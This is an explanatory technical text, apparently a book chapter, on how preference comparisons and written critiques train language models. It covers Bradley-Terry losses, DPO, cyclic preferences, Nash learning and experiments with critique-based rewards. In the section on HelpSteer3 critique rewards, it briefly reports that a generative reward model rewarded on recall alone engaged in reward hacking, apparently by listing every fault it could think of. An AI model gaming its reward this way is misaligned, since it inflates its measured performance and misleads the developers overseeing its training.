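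Annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In the final evaluation, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

Annotators were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The policy was therefore trained with one feedback function and evaluated with another, and an annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two outputs in opposite ways.

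### How a ranking becomes pairs

A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each output pairs with K − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The earlier ranking of answers about boiling an egg, A > B > D > C, yields six pairs: A beats B, D and C; B beats D and C; and D beats C. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs and is much faster for an annotator than answering 36 separate questions.

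The pairwise comparisons from a single ranking contain overlapping information. Four outputs form six pairs, which could produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns if the choices were independent, but only 24 patterns correspond to a strict ranking. For nine outputs, the 36 pairs together carry at most 18.5 bits.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each output appeared in up to K − 1 separate updates and the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. They solved this by using all the pairs from a prompt in a single update, so the reward model processes each output only once. They also divided the loss by the number of pairs, since a ranking of nine outputs would otherwise count six times as much as a ranking of four.

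### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn scores into choices, the Bradley-Terry model gives each output a positive strength, e raised to the power of its score, and assumes that people choose an output with a probability equal to its share of the total strength:

P(A beats B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(x, A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

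where σ is the same logistic function as in the KTO objective. Only the difference between the scores remains.

The developer now looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product of such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

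loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Both OpenAI papers include the minus sign in the loss, but Fernandes and colleagues omit it in their preprint. Minimising the loss as printed there would train the reward model to score rejected outputs higher than preferred ones.

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
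| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A score difference of 1 means that the model predicts 73 out of 100 annotators will choose the higher-scoring output. If 73 do, that difference gives the lowest average loss, about 0.58. A difference of 3 would raise the average loss to about 0.86, because the 27 dissenting choices would each have a loss of about 3.05. More disagreement among annotators therefore leads to a smaller difference between the scores.

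The same reasoning relates agreement rates to score differences. Two annotators who choose independently, each with a 73% chance of picking A, agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, the 72% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured would correspond to a score difference of about 1.6. A reward model cannot be expected to predict such judgements perfectly. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training group with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly the rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

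This loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one output to the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to use that information in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators marked each preference as slight (1), ordinary (2) or strong (3). Multiplying the loss by this number raised a reward model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two outputs higher. Requiring the difference between the two outputs' scores to exceed this number left overall accuracy at 91.5%.

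### Whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea of shares of strength to a whole ranking. It assumes that the annotator first picks the best output from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for outputs A, B and C, the probability of the order A, B, C is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The next most likely order, B, A, C, has a probability of 0.216, and the complete reversal has a probability of 0.024. For two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

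Splitting the ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, gives a slightly different result. The probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C multiply to 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. Multiplying them treats the three comparisons as independent, which gives some probability to sets of answers that no ranking could produce, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Why only differences count

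Suppose a developer adds 100 to all three scores, making them 102, 101 and 100. The difference between A and B is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry probability is still 0.73. In the Plackett-Luce formula, every term in each fraction is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰, which cancels. Doubling the scores raises the Bradley-Terry probability to 0.88, because the difference between A and B becomes 2.

The constant can differ between inputs, because annotators never compare an answer about eggs with a summary of a contract. A score of 3 for the answer and 1 for the summary therefore does not show that the answer is better. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that human-written texts averaged 0, but a single shift for all inputs does not make scores comparable across inputs.

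In principle, this ambiguity does little harm during reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to all rewards for an input changes every policy's average reward on that input by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes advantage of this freedom. It starts from the same identity as KTO, in which the reward is c times the policy's log-ratio plus c · log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible texts, but in the Bradley-Terry model it cancels, which leaves

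loss = −log σ(c · log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − c · log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where y₁ is the preferred output and y₂ the rejected one. The policy's own log-ratios, multiplied by c, serve as the scores. If c is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are 12 and 2, the scores differ by 1 and the loss is again 0.31.

Log-ratios of −3 and −13 would give the same loss. A policy can therefore satisfy the objective while making the preferred output less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability removed from both outputs goes to texts that the annotators never saw. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that, in theory, DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its fixed dataset covers the outputs of every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning with fresh outputs needs coverage only of the best policy's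 outputs.

If only one annotator judges a pair and chooses A, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, even though a second annotator might have chosen B. Identity Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, avoids pushing the scores apart indefinitely by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed score difference.

### When a single score can represent comparisons

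DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the assumption that every output has a score. A pairwise feedback function need not behave that way, since it can return any answer for any pair. Scores can reproduce a set of strict choices only under two conditions:

- Swapping the outputs must only swap the answer. If h(x, A, B) is "first", then h(x, B, A) must be "second".
- Preferences must not form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

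These conditions are also sufficient when the set of outputs is finite, because we can score each output by the number of others it beats. For the egg answers, the scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C.

Bradley-Terry scores can fail to match annotators' choice probabilities even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The natural measure of a preference's strength is the logarithm of its odds, which equals the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model. According to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), matching scores exist if the strengths of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero for every three items. Suppose 73% of annotators choose A over B, 73% choose B over C and 73% choose A over C. The strengths are then about 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. A reward model that matched the first two figures would predict that 88%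 choose A over C, instead of 73%.

### Order effects

The swapping condition fails if people favour whichever output they see first or last. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression. They add that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which would explain the gap without any order effect.

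Showing each pair in both orders can separate these explanations. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) counts an order bias when the evaluator picks the output in the same position both times, and applies its tests to crowdworkers as well as models. This count should be compared with a chance baseline, since an evaluator choosing at random would pick whichever output was shown first both times in a quarter of cases.

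Even if the whole gap in HelpSteer2 were an order effect, it would have little effect on data with randomised positions. The gap corresponds to a bonus of about 0.13 on the second response's score. For two outputs whose scores differ by 1, the better one would win 75.6% of the time when shown second and 70.5% when shown first, which averages to 73.0%, compared with 73.1% without the bonus. Language models used as judges can be much less consistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, they gave the same verdict after the responses swapped positions in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

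### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a tie, because the two responses' chances of winning always add up to 1. The developers of InstructGPT invited annotators to record ties, then dropped them from the reward model's training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered no tie option, because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Ties still arose when they averaged the three most similar judgements for each task and rounded the result, which was 0 for 22% of tasks. For example, two slight preferences for one response and one for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to 0. The researchers excluded all tasks with a result of 0 as too uncertain for training.

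Dropping ties discards useful information, because a tie is evidence that two scores should be close. A developer could instead count a tie as half a win for each output, which makes the loss lowest when the scores are equal.

Excluding data also makes annotators look more consistent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar judgements per task and removed tasks where even those differed widely, and to 0.878 when they also removed ties.

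### Cycles

The usual ways of collecting comparisons can rarely reveal a cycle. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked outputs from best to worst, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The absence of cycles from such data is therefore weak evidence of how people would answer if they judged each pair separately.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that preference cycles are quite possible, and Raheja and Pochhi assert that people's preferences do contain them. A cycle can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might choose summary A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity and C over A for its brevity. The instructions for the Reddit summaries allow this because they give six qualities and no fixed trade-off between them. These arguments give reasons to expect cycles but don't measure them.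 *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the existence of cyclic preferences in individuals a subject of longstanding research.

The evidence on text comes largely from sources other than human comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models judging long answers violate transitivity at rates between 4.7% and 15.3%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on cycles constructed by switching between ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, which no annotator had expressed as preferences.

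An observed cycle is consistent with the existence of scores. If an annotator judges three pairs independently and follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their choices will form a cycle about 13% of the time. Under the model, cycles in the two possible directions are equally likely, at 6.4% each in this example, so a clear excess in one direction would be evidence against it.

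Pooled preferences can also form cycles when no individual annotator's preferences do. Suppose three annotators rank the same outputs A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A reward model trained on their pooled choices fits them best by giving all three outputs the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this explanation to language models, whose inconsistent choices may come from a mixture of consistent orderings.

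### Learning a general preference function

One reply is to learn the pairwise function directly instead of assigning scores. A general preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) takes both outputs and returns the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent cycles of any strength, whereas any set of scores gets at least one pair wrong on a strict cycle of three outputs.

An unrestricted function might still give inconsistent results when the two outputs are swapped. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that prevent this by computing a quantity s with s(y, y′) = −s(y′, y). One example places every output on a circle and sets s to the sine of the angle from one output to the other. Three outputs spaced 120 degrees apart then each beat the next with s = 0.87, or a probability of 0.70.

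With cyclic preferences there may be no best output, so training needs a different goal. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes the standard choice of treating training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an output, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that output to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. For the three pooled annotators, that policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, but if everyone preferred A, it would always produce A.

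As in ordinary training, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating models, writes the objective as

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)] − τ · KL(π₁, π_ref) + τ · KL(π₂, π_ref)

where y comes from π₁, y′ comes from π₂ and τ sets the size of the penalties. The first policy tries to raise J and the second tries to lower it, so the opposite signs penalise both for moving away.

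*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also argues for this approach in cases without cycles, because maximising reward can conflict with people's preferences even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. For example, if one policy always produces outputs that score 0, and another produces outputs that score 4 in 60% of cases and −10 in the rest, the second wins about 59% of comparisons but has an average reward of −1.6. Whether winning more comparisons makes it the better policy depends on how bad its failures are, since a comparison counts a disastrous output as one loss, the same as a slightly weaker one.

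General preference functions also take more computation to use. A reward model scores eight outputs in eight evaluations, whereas a function that reads two outputs at a time needs 28 to compare them all, or 56 to check both orders. Models that give each output its own position, like the points on the circle, avoid this. Training is also harder, because each policy's target moves as its opponent changes. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) identifies speed of convergence and robustness to noise as crucial, since human judgements are expensive and unreliable. Its method adjusts the updates so that the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

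Reading both outputs together does not guarantee better predictions on ordinary data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model on the HelpSteer2 comparisons to read two responses and name the better one. Its best version scored 90.0% on RewardBench, while a plain Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 91.5%. Each RewardBench pair has one designated better answer, so the pairwise model could not have scored higher by representing cyclic preferences.

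## Written critiques used to train language models

A comparison records which of two outputs an annotator prefers, but not why. A written critique such as "This leaves out that they have only dated for two months" identifies a problem and mostly shows how to fix it. For critiques, the feedback function is h : X × Y → F, where F is the set of all written comments.

Training a language model requires numbers, which written critiques don't supply. A developer can average scores or turn rankings into score differences, but can't average two comments or order them from low to high. A critique must therefore be converted into another form before it can change a model's parameters, and the conversion can lose much of what the annotator wrote.

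### Two experiments with Reddit summaries

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used a language model to turn written critiques into revised summaries. A 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model summarised 100 Reddit posts, and two of the researchers wrote critiques of the summaries. In one critique, the researcher wrote that the summary was mostly correct but should mention that the couple had not yet talked about a future together. For each post, the model then received the post, its summary and the critique, and wrote 20 revised summaries, called refinements.

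The researchers used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, to select the refinement closest to the critique. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected refinements. On 100 new posts, its summaries won 51% of comparisons with summaries by the posts' own authors, while GPT-3 fine-tuned on the uncorrected summaries won 44%. These results have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the only judge was one of the researchers, so the difference is weak evidence that the critiques helped.

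In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 31 hired annotators and 5,000 training posts. For each post, the same annotator chose the better of two summaries, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal summary. The critique had to address the third summary's most important shortcoming.

With these critiques, selecting refinements by similarity no longer worked. The selected refinement beat a random one only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the new critiques were more varied, whereas the earlier ones often described what the summary should contain. They instead asked the language model whether each of five refinements incorporated the critique, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". This refinement beat a random one 56% of the time. Keeping the longest refinement would have done better,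 at 65%.

The table shows how the trained models compared with the annotators' ideal summaries. Each method learned from 5,000 posts.

| Method | Win rate against the ideal summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on critiques and refinements together | 26.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements | 36.0% |
| Sampling 64 summaries and keeping the one preferred by a reward model trained on the comparisons | 45.1% |
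| Fine-tuning on refinements, then keeping the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The ideal summaries were a harder standard, since judges preferred them to the Reddit authors' summaries 72% of the time, so the figure of 36.0% does not mean that the method had become worse since 2022. But with only 100 critiques, the number used in 2022, fine-tuning on refinements now did no better than fine-tuning on uncorrected summaries, with both winning 19.6% of comparisons.

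Refinements were about as useful for training as the ideal summaries, although the ideal summaries were of higher quality. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate because another model wrote them, and they found that the model's loss was lower on such texts.

Comparisons alone did better than critiques alone, but they required generating 64 summaries for every post. Combining the two did best, and the researchers infer that the model learns different things from each kind of feedback. They did not apply the best-of-64 step to a model fine-tuned on the ideal summaries, so it is unclear how much of the final gain came from critiques and how much would have followed fine-tuning on any decent summaries.

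### The time a critique takes

Scheurer and colleagues also timed the annotators, excluding times below 20 seconds or above seven minutes. The last two columns follow from the average times.

| Task | Average time | Items per hour | Hours for 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 59 | 85 |
| Writing a critique | 182.5 seconds | 20 | 253 |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 18 | 272 |

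Annotators took about three times as long to write a critique as to make a comparison. The reward model trained on comparisons therefore achieved its better result with about a third of the time that the 5,000 critiques took.

Writing a summary took only 13 seconds longer than criticising one. Annotators were instructed to write the ideal summary last, when they already knew the post and had thought about what a summary should cover, which may have saved them time. The summaries were also limited to 48 tokens. For a long report or a computer program, writing a sentence of criticism would probably take far less time than a rewrite, but this experiment did not test that.

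### Four routes from a critique to an update

Rewriting is one of several ways to train on a critique. Suppose a policy answers the earlier question about soft-boiled eggs with "Twelve minutes," and an annotator writes, "Twelve minutes makes the yolk hard. Six is enough, and the water should be boiling."

Scheurer and colleagues used critiques to refine answers, then trained a policy to imitate the refinements. A model is given the prompt x, the answer and the critique, and generates a refinement y′, such as "About six minutes in boiling water." Training then minimises −log π(y′ | x). If the policy gives the refinement a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, and it falls as the refinement becomes more probable. The policy is given only the prompt during this step, so it needs no critique when people use it. It learns about the six minutes and the boiling water, but not the explanation about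 the hard yolk. If the refining model doesn't use the critique, the policy learns nothing from the annotator.

A second route is to predict the critique. The model receives the prompt and "Twelve minutes." and learns to write the annotator's comment, which means raising p(f | x, y). A developer can also train on the answer and the critique jointly, with the loss

−log p(y, f | x) = −log p(f | x, y) − log p(y | x)

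This holds because the probability of the pair is the probability of the answer times the probability of the critique given that answer. The preprint of *Bridging the Gap* has a sign error in this formula. If the policy gives "Twelve minutes." a probability of 0.3 and the critique a probability of 0.001 given that answer, the loss is 1.2 + 6.9 = 8.1.

The last term is a problem here because reducing it makes "Twelve minutes." more probable. The joint loss suits outputs worth imitating. For a bad output, the developer can keep only the critique term. The policy is then not trained directly on a better answer, but the same parameters produce both critiques and answers, so learning that twelve minutes hardens a yolk may still improve its answers.

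The third route reverses the prediction and conditions on the critique, training p(y | x, f). The model receives the prompt together with the comment about the hard yolk and learns to produce "Twelve minutes.", the answer that earned the comment. When people use the model, the developer inserts a comment that a good answer would earn, such as "Correct." Bayes' rule shows why this can work:

p(y | x, f) = p(f | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(f | x)

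Suppose the policy answers "Twelve minutes" 60% of the time and "About six minutes" 40% of the time. Annotators would write "Correct" about the first in 1% of cases and about the second in 50%. Given the comment "Correct", the probability of the six-minute answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 97%. This way, the model can learn from bad answers without becoming more likely to give them when asked for good ones. But it needs examples of praise, and the annotators of the Reddit summaries were instructed to write praise only if they found no shortcoming.

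Finally, a developer can convert the critique to a reward. A second model reads the comment and scores the answer, perhaps with −1 for the whole answer, or with −1 for the word "Twelve" and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that even rewards for individual passages reduce the text to the kind of numerical signal reinforcement learning already had. In this example, the passage-level reward preserves the location of the error, but the policy has to find "six" by trial and error.

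### Refining and predicting with a machine critic

Song and colleagues tested the first two routes within reinforcement learning. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, wrote all the critiques of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The results are therefore evidence about critiques as a format, but not about human annotators.

The aim was to improve the policy's first answer, since users rarely supply a critique and wait for a second attempt. The obvious method is to let the policy answer, show it a critique, let it answer again, and reward both answers. Policies trained this way became better at using critiques, but on most tests their first answers were about as good as those of policies trained without critiques.

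The researchers' version of refine-and-imitate trains the policy to give its second answer in response to the original prompt alone. Each second answer y₁ has a weight:

weight = reward of y₁ − average reward of the first answers to the same prompt

Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight second answers are correct after the critiques. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, the average reward of the first answers is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each second answer a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training makes it more probable. An incorrect second answer would have a negative weight and become less probable, whereas plain imitation could only discard it. A common alternative is to subtract the average reward of the second answers, but when the critiques lead to all correct answers, as here, that average is 1, so every weight is 0 and the policy learns nothing.

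For the second route, the researchers kept the two rewarded attempts and added the loss −log p(f | x, y). They treated the answer as fixed, which removes the troublesome term of the joint loss. The first three rows of the table show the share of first answers that were correct, and the last row shows the score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4.1-mini gave first answers.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Refine and imitate | Predict the critique |
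|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench (writing tasks) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on the puzzles and modest elsewhere. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles were much alike, which was less true of the mathematics and writing tasks. They also give a theoretical reason why critiques help when the policy starts out weak. If only 3.4% of answers succeed, the policy needs about 30 attempts for each success. Rewards provide little guidance between successes, while critiques give the policy information about every failure.

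To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. With refine-and-imitate, this lowered accuracy on both tasks they tried (Knights and Knaves, and mathematics), so the critiques must have contained useful information beyond the verdict.

A critique could include parts of the solution. The critic has about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, and a critic that can solve a puzzle can reveal a step while pointing out a mistake. An annotator who cannot solve the puzzle could not do this.

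### Criticising a group of attempts

A policy can also learn from several failures at once. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GOLF, which builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in a group fails, every reward is 0 and equals the average, so the policy does not change.

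GOLF collects the failed answers and their critiques in one prompt and has the policy write refinements. For the egg question, the prompt might contain "Twelve minutes.", the remark that soft-boiled eggs are a popular breakfast, and a critique of each. If all the original answers failed but a refinement succeeds, the refinement replaces one of the failures. The group's average reward rises to 1/8, so the refinement is 0.875 above average and the seven remaining failures are each 0.125 below. GOLF also rewards the policy for writing good refinements, which should improve the replacements over time.

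No annotator wrote critiques for this experiment either, and their source depended on the task:

- For chat, Qwen3-235B supplied both the critiques and the rewards.
- For mathematics, the critic saw the correct answer before commenting.
- For instructions with checkable requirements, the researchers turned checking programs into sentences.
- For programming, the critiques came from running the code, and included error messages and failed tests.

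With Qwen-3-8B as the policy, GOLF averaged 69.3 on the chat benchmarks. A method that used critiques of single answers and one that used only rewards from pairwise comparisons both averaged 67.0. GOLF solved 58.5% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GRPO solved 55.1%. On programming problems, GOLF scored 47.7% and GRPO scored 44.1%.

The reported gain for Llama-3.1-8B on the chat benchmarks is much larger, with GOLF averaging 50.2 against 40.9 for the best alternative, but one of the scores in GOLF's average looks wrong. The table lists a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 69.7% for GOLF and 43.2% for the comparison-only baseline. The text reports a 12.7% improvement on that benchmark, which would put GOLF at about 48.7%. GOLF's average would then be 46.7, still the highest.

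Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF matched the baseline's final chat performance in fewer than half as many training steps, but each step includes an extra round of refinements, so the saving in computation is smaller.

Removing the critiques and keeping only the failed attempts lowered average performance by 18.9% on chat and 4.9% on mathematics. Keeping a single answer with its critique and removing the other attempts lowered performance by 12.2% and 6.6%. In mathematics, seeing several failures therefore helped slightly more than critiques from a critic that knew the answer.

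### Human critiques as a standard for machine critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts human-written critiques into rewards and uses them to train a generative reward model, which writes its own critique of two responses before naming the better one. The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their judgements of pairs of responses.

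Developers usually reward a generative reward model for naming the response that annotators preferred. With only two options, the model can often be right for a bad reason. Asked to compare "About six minutes." with "Twelve minutes.", it might choose the first because the second is "too curt". When researchers compared models' critiques with human ones, they judged the critique flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task.

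The researchers therefore added a bonus for resembling the human critique:

- 0 if the model names the wrong response
- 1 if it names the right response but its critique differs too much from the annotator's
- 1 + λ if it names the right response and its critique is similar enough, where λ is at most 1

An output in the wrong format receives −1. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, measures similarity by listing the main points of both critiques and counting those they share. Suppose the annotator makes two points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision, the share of the model's points that match, is 1/3, and recall, the share of the annotator's points that the model found, is 1/2. The F1 score combines them as 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. The bonus requires more than 0.5, so this critique does not earn it. The researchers avoided using recall alone because it encouraged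 reward hacking, presumably because a model can raise its recall by listing every fault it can think of.

Most preference datasets contain no critiques. To use these datasets too, Wang and colleagues trained another model on HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus reward, and kept updating it as the generative reward model's critiques changed. With the predicted bonuses, they could train on 164,000 comparisons. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards.

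Across seven tests of choosing the better response, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%. The effect was clearer when the researchers used the reward models to train chat policies. Averaged over four language-model judges, the policy trained with the bonus won 52% of comparisons against the one trained without it and lost 39%.

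### How much a critique tells a developer

A written comment can carry far more information than a one-bit comparison, but some of that information is unrelated to the output's quality. For example, "Twelve minutes makes the yolk hard" and "Far too long for a runny centre" make the same point about a boiled-egg recipe but share no words. If annotators would express a point in ten equally likely ways, even a model that identifies the point perfectly has an average loss of at least log 10, or about 2.3, from the phrasing alone when it predicts the critique.

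A critique may also contain something the model could have worked out alone. In the 2023 Reddit experiment, refinements beat the original summaries 59.4% of the time when written without a critique and 63.9% of the time when written with one, so about two thirds of the improvement over 50% came from asking for a rewrite. The critiques did help the model fix faults it would otherwise have missed. Seeing the critique raised the share of refinements that dealt with its main point from 30.8%, though only to 49.6%.

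Part of this loss is due to the models' limited abilities. In a simpler test of following feedback, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specified offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and a 6.7-billion-parameter version in 8.2%. The 8-billion-parameter policies in the 2026 experiments made good use of much more complicated critiques, so the 2023 figures probably understate how much a current model could gain from the same comments.

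The critiques can be incomplete. Annotators reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming, but nobody checked this independently. The critiques may also have identified the wrong priority. Annotators' ideal summaries addressed the critique's main point only 74% of the time, even though the same person wrote both for a given post. The 48-token limit may have forced some of these omissions, but in those cases the annotator still chose to leave out what their own critique had asked for.

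None of these experiments measured how often human critiques were wrong. An error can do more harm in a critique than in a comparison, because a mistaken comparison only favours the worse of two existing outputs, while a mistaken critique can introduce a new error. For example, an annotator who wrongly believes that soft-boiled eggs need twelve minutes can cause a model to rewrite a correct answer, and the policy then learns to reproduce the incorrect version word for word.

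Judging critiques by their points instead of their wording can still penalize a sound critique for making a different point from the annotator's. "It doesn't say whether to start in cold water" is a sound criticism of "Twelve minutes.", but its F1 score against the comment about the hard yolk is 0. Some of the critiques that Wang and colleagues counted as flawed may therefore have been sound remarks that the annotator did not make.

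Even so, the human critiques provided information that a capable model lacked. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 machine critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini matched 24 of the labels (49%) when it was asked directly whether each critique was correct, without seeing the human critique. It matched 42 (86%) when it compared the main points of each machine critique with those of the human one. The sample is small, and the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%, but that whole range is well above 49%.

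## An experiment in which ratings and rankings disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether scores and comparisons measure the same opinion, as developers often assume, by collecting both kinds of feedback on the same outputs. If they do, an annotator who would give output A a 6 and output B a 4 should also choose A on seeing the two together. The two kinds of feedback disagreed for more than half of the pairs.

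### Two protocols for the same 500 pairs

The outputs came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of outputs. Some saw one output at a time and scored it from 1 to 7. Others saw both outputs and chose the better one or declared a tie. Both groups were instructed to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgement.

Thirteen workers scored outputs and another 13 compared them. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers pooled the answers of three. They took the majority choice for comparisons and the average, rounded to a whole number, for scores. The output with the higher pooled score counted as preferred, and equal scores counted as a tie. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 6 become 5, and scores of 3, 4 and 4 become 4, so the first output is preferred.

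GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs under both protocols. The table groups the results by how the converted scores relate to the direct comparisons.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Tie in the scores only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |

The protocols therefore disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people gave the feedback and 58% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) Outright reversals were a small part of the disagreement. With human feedback, one protocol recorded a tie and the other a winner in 45.0% of all pairs.

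Many of these one-sided ties could come from the forms. The comparison form labelled its third option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", while nothing discouraged workers from giving two outputs the same score. Rounding the average scores also created ties, since 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. Overall, 40.8% of pairs tied on scores and 30.9% tied in comparisons. The comparison prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't offer a tie. The researchers recorded one whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the outputs, which happened for 47.1% of pairs.

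### How much of the disagreement could be noise

Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison protocol by checking a fourth worker's choice against the majority of the other three, and found 62.7% agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 40.6% agreement between protocols because it includes half a point for each case where only one side declares a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between protocols is 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63.1%.

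By this measure, switching from comparisons to scores caused no more disagreement than switching to another worker. Neither figure is impressive, because under the half-point rule, scores and comparisons that were unrelated but kept their overall shares of ties and wins would still reach about 56% agreement.

The protocol may have had an effect even though 62.7% and 63.1% are close. The first figure compares a pooled answer with one person's, while the second compares two pooled answers, which should be steadier. A proper baseline would have a second group of workers score the same outputs one at a time, to show how often two sets of converted scores disagree. Bansal and colleagues repeated their analysis with different sets of three workers, and the disagreement varied by only 1.6 percentage points. But any two sets of three drawn from the same four people share at least two members, so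 this is weak evidence of how new workers would answer.

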